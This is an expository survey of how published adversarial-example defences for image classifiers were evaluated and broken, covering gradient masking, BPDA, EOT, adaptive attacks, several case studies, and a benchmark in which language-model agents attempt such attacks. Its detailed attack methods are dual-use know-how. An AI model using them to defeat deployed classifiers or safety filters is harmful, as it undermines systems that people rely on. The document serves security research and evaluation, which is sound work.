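Thermometer encoding is a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, which changes only in jumps as the value rises. For example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.031 (about 8/255), and 80% when they added adversarial training. BPDA reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training alone retained 47%, so adding the encoding had made the model weaker. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weak attack that the designers used during training.

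### Randomness and long computations

A randomised defence gives a different gradient each time the attacker runs the model. Suppose raising a pixel value increases the loss with an average slope of 1, but individual measurements of the slope are normally distributed around this average with a standard deviation of 3. A single measurement then has the wrong sign 37% of the time. The average of 10 measurements has the wrong sign about 15% of the time, and the average of 25 about 5%.

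Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random draws at every step, so that the attack raises the expected loss instead of the loss for one draw. Athalye and colleagues used it against a defence that randomly resizes and pads the image. The defence's designers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack over many more random choices as computationally impossible. EOT reduced the accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the model mislabelled the image in all ten trials.

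A defence that repeatedly processes the image behaves like a very deep network. Backpropagation multiplies derivatives along the chain, so the gradient can become too small or too large to be much use to an attacker. A hundred factors of 0.5 give about 10⁻³⁰, and a hundred factors of 1.5 give about 4 × 10¹⁷. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to remove perturbations before classification, and its designers considered it too deep to attack from end to end. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to skip the whole purification step on the backward pass, and accuracy fell from a reported 46% to 9%.

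An attacker can also get around a long computation by searching only among images that the computation would leave unchanged. Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one it can find among the outputs of an image generator, so an attacker can look for adversarial examples among those outputs. Athalye and colleagues found some, but the defence's search was imperfect and altered even these images, so the attack failed. They then tried BPDA, which succeeded only 45% of the time.

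### The nine defences of 2018

These cases come from a survey of defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. Athalye and colleagues examined all nine whose claimed white-box robustness had no mathematical proof, and concluded that seven relied on masked gradients.

| Defence | Cause of masking | Dataset | Accuracy left |
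|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | jumps | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | jumps and randomness | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | misleading gradients | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | randomness | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | randomness | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | long computation | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
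| Defense-GAN | long computation | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | none found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The figures are for each defence alone, without any adversarial training its designers combined with it. They can't be used to rank the defences, because the datasets and budgets differ. For example, cascade adversarial training was tested with half the budget used for the other CIFAR-10 defences.

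Athalye and colleagues count six of the seven as completely circumvented and Defense-GAN as partly circumvented. One of the six, local intrinsic dimensionality, is a doubtful example of masking. It is a method for detecting adversarial examples, and its designers said they did not intend it as a defence. It failed against examples that the original network misclassified with high confidence, even though they were made without trying to fool the detector. This shows that the method was poorly evaluated, but not necessarily that it masked gradients.

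### Warning signs

Some results are impossible if the attack is working properly, so they reveal a problem even when nobody knows its cause. Athalye and colleagues list several, and Carlini and colleagues recommend similar checks for evaluations.

A multi-step attack should do at least as well as a single-step attack, because it can explore further with the same information. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a local maximum or used a poor step size. Stochastic activation pruning, a defense that randomly switches off parts of the network, was originally tested only with a single-step attack, so this comparison was not possible.

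A white-box attacker can always ignore the gradients and run a black-box attack, so the best white-box attack should be at least as strong as the best black-box attack. The results in the paper that introduced the thermometer encoding defense fail this check. Combined with adversarial training, the defense kept 80% accuracy under the paper's white-box attack, but only 67% under a black-box attack that used adversarial examples made for another network. For the same reason, trying 100,000 random points within the perturbation budget should not uncover adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed.

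With an unlimited budget, an attacker can replace the image with one from another class, so accuracy should fall to zero. A large finite budget can be nearly as good a test of the attack. Carlini and colleagues note that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image into the same solid grey, so no model can do better than guessing. In the ballot study, an attack using cross-entropy loss left one network with 100% accuracy, even though the budget was large enough to turn every filled bubble into a blank one.

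Raising ε should never raise robust accuracy, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. But the measured accuracy of the ballot-reading VGG-16 rose from 0% at ε = 64/255 to 45.3% at ε = 255/255.

Researchers still use these checks. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. With a large ε, 400 steps of PGD defeated every model except Hyperprior, and the paper attributes Hyperprior's apparent robustness to masking. But an attack that succeeds at a large ε may still fail badly at a small one, as DeepFool did on AttackBench's model with obscured gradients.

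*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses similar checks for a new network component. Part of its evidence is that the component's advantage stays the same as the attack gets stronger. That could also happen if the component keeps the attack from finding adversarial examples that exist, so comparing white-box and black-box attacks is more informative.

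*DRIFT* (2025) checks the gradient by moving the image slightly in random directions and comparing the measured change in the loss with the change the gradient predicts. It reports differences of roughly 0.001 to 0.01 and concludes that the gradients are informative. But the typical gradient had a length of 1.67, and a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the slope in a random direction would usually be about 0.004. Unless the reported differences are relative, they are about as large as the slopes being checked.

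### Automatic indicators of a failed attack

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned such checks into six automatic tests, each with a suggested repair.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero or the program can't compute it | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | tiny random changes alter the loss by 10% or more on average | average the gradients |
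| Silent success | the attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that fails | keep the best image |
| Incomplete optimisation | the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | the image fools a substitute model but not the real one | include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained failure | the attack fails even with no limit on ε | change the loss |

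Silent success is a programming fault unrelated to the model. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of four popular libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks.

They applied the indicators to seven defences, most of which other researchers had already shown to be weak, and used the results to fix the attacks. The table gives robust accuracy on 100 images per defence.

| Defence | Main faults detected | Original attack | Repaired attack |
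|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | zero gradients | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | unstable loss, silent success | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | unstable loss, silent success | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | too few steps | 48% | 0% |
| A detector of adversarial examples (Yu and colleagues) | too few steps, tiny gradients | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | no derivative, poor substitute model | 74% | 1% |
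| Deep neural rejection | too few steps, search trapped in the "reject" class | 75% | 3% |

PGD attacks triggered no indicators on an undefended network, which had a robust accuracy of 0%, or on an adversarially trained one, which had 48%. This is reassuring, but two models are too few to estimate how often the tests give false alarms. The repaired attack on k-Winners-Take-All still triggered two indicators, so the model's true robust accuracy may be even lower than 9%.

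Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD on six more recent robust models, five of them from RobustBench. For every model, the unconstrained attack failed on at least two of the ten images they tried, and they called all six evaluations unreliable. But they did not fix these attacks or report lower robust accuracies. If a search gets stuck far from the original image, that does not show that it missed an adversarial example within 8/255.

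### Planting an adversarial example

The checks so far look for signs of trouble while an attack runs. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues instead give the attack a problem that certainly has a solution. For each test image, they build a new two-class model from the defended network:

1. Draw random points well inside the budget around the image, and at least one point on its edge.
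2. Run the image and all these points through every layer of the network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer to label the image and the inner points "inside" and the other points "edge". Skip the image if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on the new model, starting from the image.

Each edge point is an adversarial example, because it lies within the budget and has a different label from the image. An attack passes if it finds an adversarial example at least 95% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues also try a similar number of random points. If random sampling works almost as well as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative.

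The original attacks failed the test for 11 of 13 published defences. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11, and the test led to breaks of the other two. For one of those two, the original attack found an adversarial example only 4% of the time in the test. The code had let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack. Fixing this and increasing the steps from 20 to 75 raised the success rate in the test to 100%, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. The other defence used a detector that the original attack had ignored. An attack on both the classifier and the detector reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

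Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, random points succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. In the other, the attack tried to move away from the network's predicted label instead of the true label, so it corrected some of the network's mistakes. The test couldn't detect this error because the new model always labels the starting image correctly.

An attack can fail the test and still be useful. For four defences, later attacks greatly reduced the measured robustness but still scored below 95% on the test, which suggests that even stronger attacks may exist.

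### When every check passes

A model can pass all the usual checks and still have adversarial examples that the attack missed. Suppose the correct class's lead falls steadily as an attacker raises ten pixel values, but does not reach zero until well outside the budget of 0.1. Suppose the lead also drops below zero if the attacker instead lowers each of the ten values by about 0.05, but only within a range 0.001 wide.

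PGD fails because it follows the gradient away from the pocket of adversarial examples. Checking the gradient or raising the perturbation budget would not expose this failure, because the gradient is correct and stable and the attack succeeds with a larger budget. Random sampling would not reveal the pocket either, since a random point within the original budget has a chance of about 1 in 10²³ of landing in it. Testing the attack on a planted adversarial example would not necessarily help, because that test uses a model with a different last layer.

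Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none. New causes of masking also keep appearing. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, reports that certain training settings in TRADES, a form of adversarial training, cause masking, which leads to overestimated robustness. It also describes incorrect gradients in evaluations of diffusion-based purification, and finds no single procedure that handles deterministic systems, random systems, and newer kinds such as AI agents.

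## What happened when published defences were attacked by people who knew how they worked?

An adaptive attack is designed to disprove the claimed robustness of a particular defence, using knowledge of how that defence works. The attacker reads the paper and the code, works out which component stops ordinary attacks, and changes the attack to get past it. AutoAttack is not adaptive in this sense, because it runs the same four attacks on every model.

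Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that hardly any defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether this better testing had produced better defences, they attacked thirteen recent ones and reduced the measured robustness of all of them.

### Thirteen defences in 2020

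The thirteen papers came from three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that each illustrated a different idea, and took only one when several seemed likely to fail in the same way. They published results for every defence they chose, including any that resisted their attacks.

At least three of the original papers contained no adaptive attack. Others reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. The table covers the eight defences for which the study gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under both the older attack and the new one. The ℓ∞ budget is about 8/255 (0.031) unless otherwise noted.

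| Defence | What the original test lacked | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | a black-box attack on the model itself | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| A new training loss (Pang and colleagues) | an attack loss suited to the model's outputs | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | numerically stable gradients | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks (budget 0.01) | enough steps | 48.4% | 0% |
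| EMPIR, an ensemble of low-precision networks | an attack designed for the ensemble | 13.5% (budget 0.1) | 1.5% |
| Mixup inference | the defence's own mixing step | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | averaging over the defence's randomness | 35% | 15% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | a loss that matched the attacker's goal | 30% | 11% |

The original accuracy figure for EMPIR was certainly too high, because the older attack was allowed perturbations more than three times as large as the new attack's and still left the model with nine times the accuracy.

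Mixup inference blends the input image with other images and averages the network's outputs. This added almost nothing to the network's robust accuracy, which is 42.5% without the defence.

Two of the defences made adversarially trained networks weaker. ME-Net deletes random pixels and fills them in again before classification. When it was combined with adversarial training, its accuracy under attack fell from 50% to 32%, while adversarial training alone gives the same kind of network more than 40%. Adding k-Winners-Take-All to adversarial training left an accuracy of only 0.16%. In both cases the designers had probably trained on examples from an attack that their defence had weakened.

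Of the remaining five defences, two were detectors, and the other three did little or no better than an undefended model. One of the three was meant to resist changes to a few pixels of an MNIST digit, and its designers reported over 75% accuracy when an attacker could change 55 pixels. The new attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as on an undefended network. A defence for speech recognition raised the median distortion an attacker needed from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536. A complicated classifier built from generative models fell below 5% accuracy on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

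### First case: error-correcting codes

Verma and Swami's defence uses several networks, each of which makes a different yes-or-no prediction about the image. Each class has a codeword listing the correct predictions for that class, and the defence chooses the class whose codeword is closest to the networks' predictions.

Suppose the codeword is 11100 for "cat" and 00111 for "dog", and the networks output 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The label is "cat". If an attacker drives the first network's output down to 0, the outputs are still closer to the codeword for "cat", at a distance of 1.05 against 1.45 for "dog". The attacker has to fool at least one more network to get "dog".

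Verma and Swami reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. At that budget an attacker can turn every image grey, so no ten-class model can do better than about 10%, and the higher figure is a sign that the defence masked its gradients. Verma and Swami took the rapid fall in accuracy on the same graph as evidence that it did not.

Tramèr and colleagues found a likely cause in the code. Each network's raw score went through a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. To calculate the attack's loss, the program then took a logarithm, applied softmax, and took another logarithm. These steps are numerically fragile because a large score can saturate the sigmoid and make the gradient round to zero, as happened with defensive distillation.

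They removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm, and replaced cross-entropy with Carlini and Wagner's loss, which works directly on the scores. Accuracy fell from 57% to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, ran each attack from five random starting points, and kept any adversarial example found along the way, which reduced accuracy to below 5%.

### Second case: an ensemble of diverse networks

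Pang and colleagues trained several networks together and rewarded differences in their predictions for the incorrect classes, hoping that no small perturbation would fool them all. This training should not interfere with gradients, so Tramèr and colleagues expected an ordinary attack to work if run properly.

Two of the published results looked odd. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble scored higher than an adversarially trained model, 30.4% against 27.8%. And PGD often did worse than a nearly identical attack that starts from the original image instead of a random point. These attacks took only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel value could move from its original level to the edge of its allowed range only if every step pushed it the same way.

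The table shows how accuracy fell as Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack, with each row adding to the one above.

| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the images that survived | 5% |
| That attack repeated | 0% |

Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no further difference, so an evaluator who used only PGD could reasonably have stopped there and reported 7%. The different attack starts with a heavily altered image that the model already gets wrong and moves along the decision boundary toward the original. None of these changes exploits anything specific to the ensemble, and adapting the attack here meant checking whether it had finished.

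### Fooling a detector as well

Some defences try to detect and reject adversarial examples. One of the thirteen adds random noise to the image and checks how much the logits change. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks.

Ordinary attacks are easy to catch this way. PGD pushes the wrong label's score as high as it can, so the network is unusually confident. A minimum-norm attack stops just over the boundary, so a little noise changes the label back. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an ordinary image of another class and altered the first image until its logits matched those of the second. In symbols, they minimised

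‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

where x′ is the altered image and xₜ the ordinary one. The classifier was wrong every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When they also averaged over the noise during the attack, it caught none.

Asymmetrical adversarial training was harder to fault, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand attack. It has a separate detector for each class, and only the predicted class's detector determines whether the image is rejected. The original attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors. If the network had labelled a cat "dog", the attack might raise the "truck" detector's score, which has no effect on whether the image is rejected. The new attack picks one wrong class and makes the network predict it and that class's detector accept the image.

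Accuracy fell to 11%, or to 37% for a version that classifies with the detectors alone. Doubling the steps to 200 and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point, so Tramèr and colleagues doubt it would drop much further.

The designers of twelve of the thirteen defences confirmed the results, and the designers of the thirteenth did not reply. The attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones in the original papers. But Tramèr and colleagues urge others not to use their attacks as templates, because for any fixed attack someone can build a weak defence that stops it.

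### Sabre

Sabre filters an image to remove adversarial noise, then passes it to an adversarially trained network. Diallo and Patras described it in a paper accepted at IEEE S&P 2024, one of the top security conferences. They reported that, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best attacks succeeded 11% of the time against Sabre and 29% against the best earlier defence.

Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, pointed out that some of the results reported for Sabre were impossible. The Sabre paper reported more than 60% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.5, where the grey-image argument again limits any model to about 10%. On a speech dataset, it reported 84% accuracy without an attack and over 95% under PGD.

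Carlini (2024) describes the cause, a bug in the evaluation code, in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*. The filter had a usable gradient, but the code wrapped it in BPDA, a technique that substitutes a stand-in for a step with no useful gradient, so the attack followed a much worse gradient than the filter's own. Changing one line to remove BPDA reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

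Diallo and Patras acknowledged this result and went on to change the code three times. Carlini broke each version with another small edit.

| Version | What misled the attack | Carlini's edit | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | BPDA replaced a good gradient | remove BPDA | 0% |
| Rounds pixel values | the substitute for rounding sloped the wrong way | add BPDA | 0% |
| Rounds values inside the filter | the gradient was zero | skip the rounding during the attack | 0% |
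| No rounding | steps along the gradient raised accuracy | reverse the steps | 4% |

The paper had not described the rounding. According to Carlini, the authors first said it was a necessary part of the defence that they had mistakenly left out of the released code, and later said the version without it matched the original experiments. The evidence for the last break is a little weaker than for the first, because the authors did not check the adversarial examples he sent them.

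In their reply, Diallo and Patras argue that accuracy rises under attack because Sabre filters more strongly when it detects more noise, which also removes noise that was already there. Carlini answers that leaving the image alone would then be a stronger attack than the ones they used. Diallo and Patras accept the grey-image argument in theory, but say it does not guarantee that an attack would find such a perturbation. This objection fails because anyone can make a grey image without running an attack. They also explain that by "adaptive attacks" they meant choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image, and that they had left attacks designed for Sabre to future work.

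### Purification with diffusion models

DiffPure, a defence from 2022, adds random noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it in many small steps. The noise should mask the adversarial perturbation, so that the diffusion model removes both and leaves a natural-looking image.

Attacking the whole process requires computing a gradient through every denoising step, which can take more memory than a graphics card has. DiffPure's original evaluation used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation numerically. This is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the solver. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) replaced it with a surrogate process that removes the same total noise in few enough steps for ordinary backpropagation. A PGD attack using this surrogate, with 20 gradients averaged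 at each step to deal with the randomness, lowered DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.4% to 46.8%.

AutoAttack would have hidden much of this drop, since it left DiffPure at 63.6% even with the surrogate's gradients. The original paper, *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), had cited DiffPure's high accuracy under the gradient-free Square Attack as direct evidence against gradient masking. But Square Attack depends on measuring whether each change helped, and a random defence makes that measurement unreliable, so the attack could have failed because of the randomness.

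Three other purifiers fell further, as the table below shows. Their designers had tested them using BPDA to skip the purification on the backward pass, but attacks that followed the gradient through the purification worked much better. Lee and Kim also retested Stable Neural ODE, the defence that had scored below its own base network when RobustBench's evaluators tried a transfer attack. It again scored below the base network, with 49.3% against 53.7%.

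Later tests support the lower figures for DiffPure. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computed exact gradients by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them, and found DiffPure and another purifier, GDMP, weaker than originally reported. *ADBM* (2024) criticises Lee and Kim's surrogate for not computing the full gradient. In its own tests, accuracy ranged from 42% to 49%, depending on how much noise the defence added.

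Lee and Kim proposed a repair that purifies the image several times with gradually changing amounts of noise, and it did better under their attack. However, *Keep It Real* objects that they tested it only with the attack that had defeated DiffPure and designed no new attack for the repaired version.

DiffBreak, an attack that Kassis and colleagues published in 2025, changes broad, smooth features of the image that a denoiser tends to keep. In tests described in *TARO* (2026), it reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0%. This is not DiffPure's accuracy at 8/255, because DiffBreak limits how different the image looks, not how much each pixel changes. The purifier that *TARO* introduces was much more robust in the same tests, including against examples made for DiffPure, but its developers ran the tests themselves.

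### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) turned each image into a stack of noisy copies at four resolutions and combined predictions from several layers of one network. They had noticed that when an attack on an image of a dog makes the final layer predict "car", earlier layers often still predict "dog".

They combined the predictions with a rule called CrossMax. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from all of that class's scores. Each class's final score is the median, or the k-th highest, of its results across the layers. Suppose an attack has fooled the third of three layers, so that they score "cat" at 5, 4 and 1, and "dog" at 3, 2 and 9. Averaging gives 3.3 for "cat" and 4.7 for "dog", so the third layer alone changes the label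 to "dog". After CrossMax's subtractions, the scores are 0, 0 and −8 for "cat" and −2, −2 and 0 for "dog". The medians are 0 and −2, so the label stays "cat".

Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the defence scored about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) without adversarial training. Adversarial training raised the scores to 78% and 51%, better than any model on RobustBench at the time. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also found that attacks on their model produced changes people could recognise, such as cat-like features when the target was "cat". They suggested that models with this property tend to be robust.

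Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the model with the released code and attacked 100 images from each dataset. In the test with planted adversarial examples, the original attack succeeded only 60% of the time, short of the 95% needed to pass. Because the model uses a median, its score depends on one layer at a time, and that layer keeps changing, which makes the gradient a poor guide for an attack. They therefore made adversarial examples for a copy of the model that used a plain average, then tested them on the real model.

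| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + examples made without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Zhang and colleagues agree that the changes are often recognisable, but conclude that this is no guarantee of robustness.

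The first version of the paper attacking multi-resolution self-ensembles contained a serious error. It reported accuracy near zero, but the attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the perturbation limit to the previous round's result instead of the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that perturbations reached about 16/255 after two rounds and could grow to 160/255. The attackers acknowledged the mistake and corrected the paper. They now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program, which would have caught the error.

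Fort's own attack, kept within 8/255, left a stronger version of the model with more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a figure he calls preliminary. This is higher than Zhang and colleagues' 14% but less than half of the original 48%.

He also argues that some successful attacks should not count against the model, because they change what people see. At a lecture, he showed two altered images with a short list of possible labels, and the audience mostly chose the same wrong labels as the model. Two images and a restricted choice of labels are not enough to show how often attacks do this.

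### A defence that partly held up

Some defences that compress and reconstruct images did better in *Keep It Real*, the 2025 study of such defences. The researchers compared ordinary compression models with realistic ones, which are trained to make their reconstructions resemble natural photographs. If compression removes the texture of a tree's leaves, a realistic model generates plausible leaves.

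The attacks were white-box PGD and several adaptive attacks. One adaptive attack used gradients from a second network trained to imitate the compression model. Another was designed to make the reconstruction as inaccurate as possible. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for a ResNet-50 under the most effective attack on each compression model.

| Compression model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
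| JPEG | 5.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| CRDR, low realism | 16.3% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| CRDR, high realism | 34.5% | 21.2% | 8.0% |
| MRIC, low realism | 26.7% | 12.2% | 2.9% |
| MRIC, high realism | 39.0% | 21.1% | 6.4% |

In each pair, the more realistic version had higher accuracy. But unless the study states otherwise, its attacks used only ten PGD steps, the same number that made the ensemble of diverse networks look robust, and MRIC was tested only against PGD. The study found that the advantage was not due to gradient masking, but a longer or better-designed attack could still lower these figures.

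The next table lists the cases from 2023 on. All figures are robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The entry for Ensemble everything everywhere is for the version without adversarial training, and its lower original figures come from the released code. The dummy-class defence is the one Yu and colleagues attacked.

| Defence | Dataset | Original test | Re-evaluation | Main reason for the gap |
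|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabre | CIFAR-10 | about 90% | 0% | bug in the attack code |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | 74% | 47% | inaccurate gradients |
| GDMP (purifier) | CIFAR-10 | 76% | 24% | gradients skipped the purification |
| ADP (purifier) | CIFAR-10 | 67% | 33% | gradients skipped the purification |
| DISCO (purifier) | CIFAR-10 | 47% | 0% | gradients skipped the purification |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | CIFAR-10 | 62–72% | 11% | CrossMax and randomness |
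| Ensemble everything everywhere | CIFAR-100 | 48% | 14% | CrossMax and randomness |
| Dummy classes | CIFAR-10 | 59% | 30% | attack pursued the wrong goal |
| High-realism compression (CRDR) | ImageNet | 21% | none so far in this table | – |

### How typical are these cases?

These tables don't show what share of all defences would fail, because nobody chose the defences at random. Carlini, who has broken more than 30 published defences, writes that those with signs of a flawed evaluation are usually easy to break. Sabre had such signs, as did a defence at the previous year's IEEE S&P, for which the reported attack success rate was only about 30% with a budget of 2.5, although pixel values run only from 0 to 1. A researcher who tries to break a defence and fails also has less to publish.

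Most defences have never had this kind of scrutiny. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) searched ten years of preprints and found 1,652 papers that seemed to propose defences. By their count, later work has shown just over thirty published defences to be ineffective, about 2% of the 1,652. The true share is higher, though still small, because the 1,652 include some false matches and many minor variants of adversarial training.

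Some of the bias may also favour stronger defences. The thirteen defences of 2020 had passed review at selective conferences, and most came with adaptive attacks, so they may well have been better than average. Zhang and colleagues say that every defence without a proof has eventually been broken, except those based on adversarial training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds that adversarial training has held up but scales poorly with model size.

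### Can language models do the attacking?

Breaking a defence by hand takes an expert's time. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether language-model agents, programs in which a language model reads files, writes code and runs it, can do it unaided. Success is easy to check by running the defence on the altered images.

The benchmark has two parts. One contains 51 implementations of defences from 46 research papers. The researchers had narrowed their search to 211 varied defences with public code, but they could not get most of them to run within a few hours, often because the code relied on outdated software. The other part contains 24 defences from a Google self-study course, rewritten to be short and easy to analyse.

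An agent receives the defence's code, 1,000 images and a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet or 0.3 for MNIST. It may also receive the paper, although this did not help in early trials. It must return altered versions of the images within the budget. The attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half of the clean accuracy.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The researchers therefore built an agent that works in four stages: run the defence on an image, make the defence differentiable, try the fast gradient sign method, and extend that attack to PGD. With Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 research defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. It failed most often at getting the code to run in a usable form, so its failures are weak evidence of the defences' robustness. No model broke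 any of the 16 defences written in an early version of the TensorFlow library.

In the version published at the ICML conference in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report better results.

| Agent | Textbook-style defences | Research defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The first two models did almost equally well on the simplified code, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the research defences, so a test using only the simplified code would have shown little of the difference between them.

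The researchers caution that a success on the benchmark does not mean the defence is definitively broken, because they may have used poor settings or a simplified version. An attack can also count as a success when it only confirms the robustness reported in the original paper, such as a robust accuracy of 40% for a classifier with a clean accuracy of 90%. Some of the defences had published breaks that the attacking models could have seen in training, though giving an agent the attack paper did not noticeably help it.

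These rates describe models from mid-2025 and earlier, so they don't show what agents can do now. The best result on the research defences rose from 21% to 37% between the two versions of the paper. The 2026 Claudini work is about attacks on language models, not image classifiers.

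## How much robustness do the best models have, and does one number describe it?

Adversarial training is the main kind of defence that has kept most of its measured robustness when outsiders have attacked it, though it offers no proof of robustness. The leading models on RobustBench all use it.

### Adversarial training as a min–max problem

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to make the loss J small on the training images. Mądry and colleagues proposed making it small on the worst allowed version of each image instead:

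min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the perturbation δ that raises the loss most, and the designer solves the outer minimization.

For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution. If w is the difference between the weight vectors of the correct class and its rival, an ℓ∞ attacker can lower the correct class's lead by up to ε·‖w‖₁. With w = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, a lead of 2 can fall to 1.3. Training can protect the label by increasing the lead or by shrinking the weights.

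Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the training program approximates it with PGD. It takes a batch of images, runs PGD on them for perhaps ten steps, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, which keep their original labels. It then makes new adversarial examples for the next batch, because the weights have changed.

The extra gradients slow training. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 30 seconds per pass through the training data for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3 for ordinary training. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.0% to 46.34%. The network's accuracy under 20-step PGD was 25 percentage points higher on the training images than on the test images. More training data can narrow this gap, which helps explain why many of the best models train on millions of synthetic images.

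### Why the gains have largely survived

Adversarial training changes only the weights. The finished model has no added step that rounds, randomises or purifies the image, so an attacker can usually get useful gradients from it. It has also been trained against a fairly strong attack.

AutoAttack is known to have overestimated robust accuracy by more than 0.13 percentage points for only five of the 98 defended models on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list in April 2026. All five used an unusual component or combined several networks. For most of the others, nobody had submitted a stronger attack, so the lack of a larger known error is weak evidence that AutoAttack's results were accurate. But developers had run another strong attack on 11 of their own adversarially trained models, and it lowered the scores by at most 0.13 points.

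Two of the five exceptions use MeanSparse, a component added to a network after adversarial training to suppress small variations in its internal features. The table includes a third MeanSparse model, from RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list. The adaptive attack is APGD with BPDA, which replaces the component's poor gradient with a more useful one.

| Network | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, adaptive attack |
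|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

AutoAttack showed a gain of one to two points each time, but the adaptive attack removed it. The remaining robustness comes from the underlying adversarial training.

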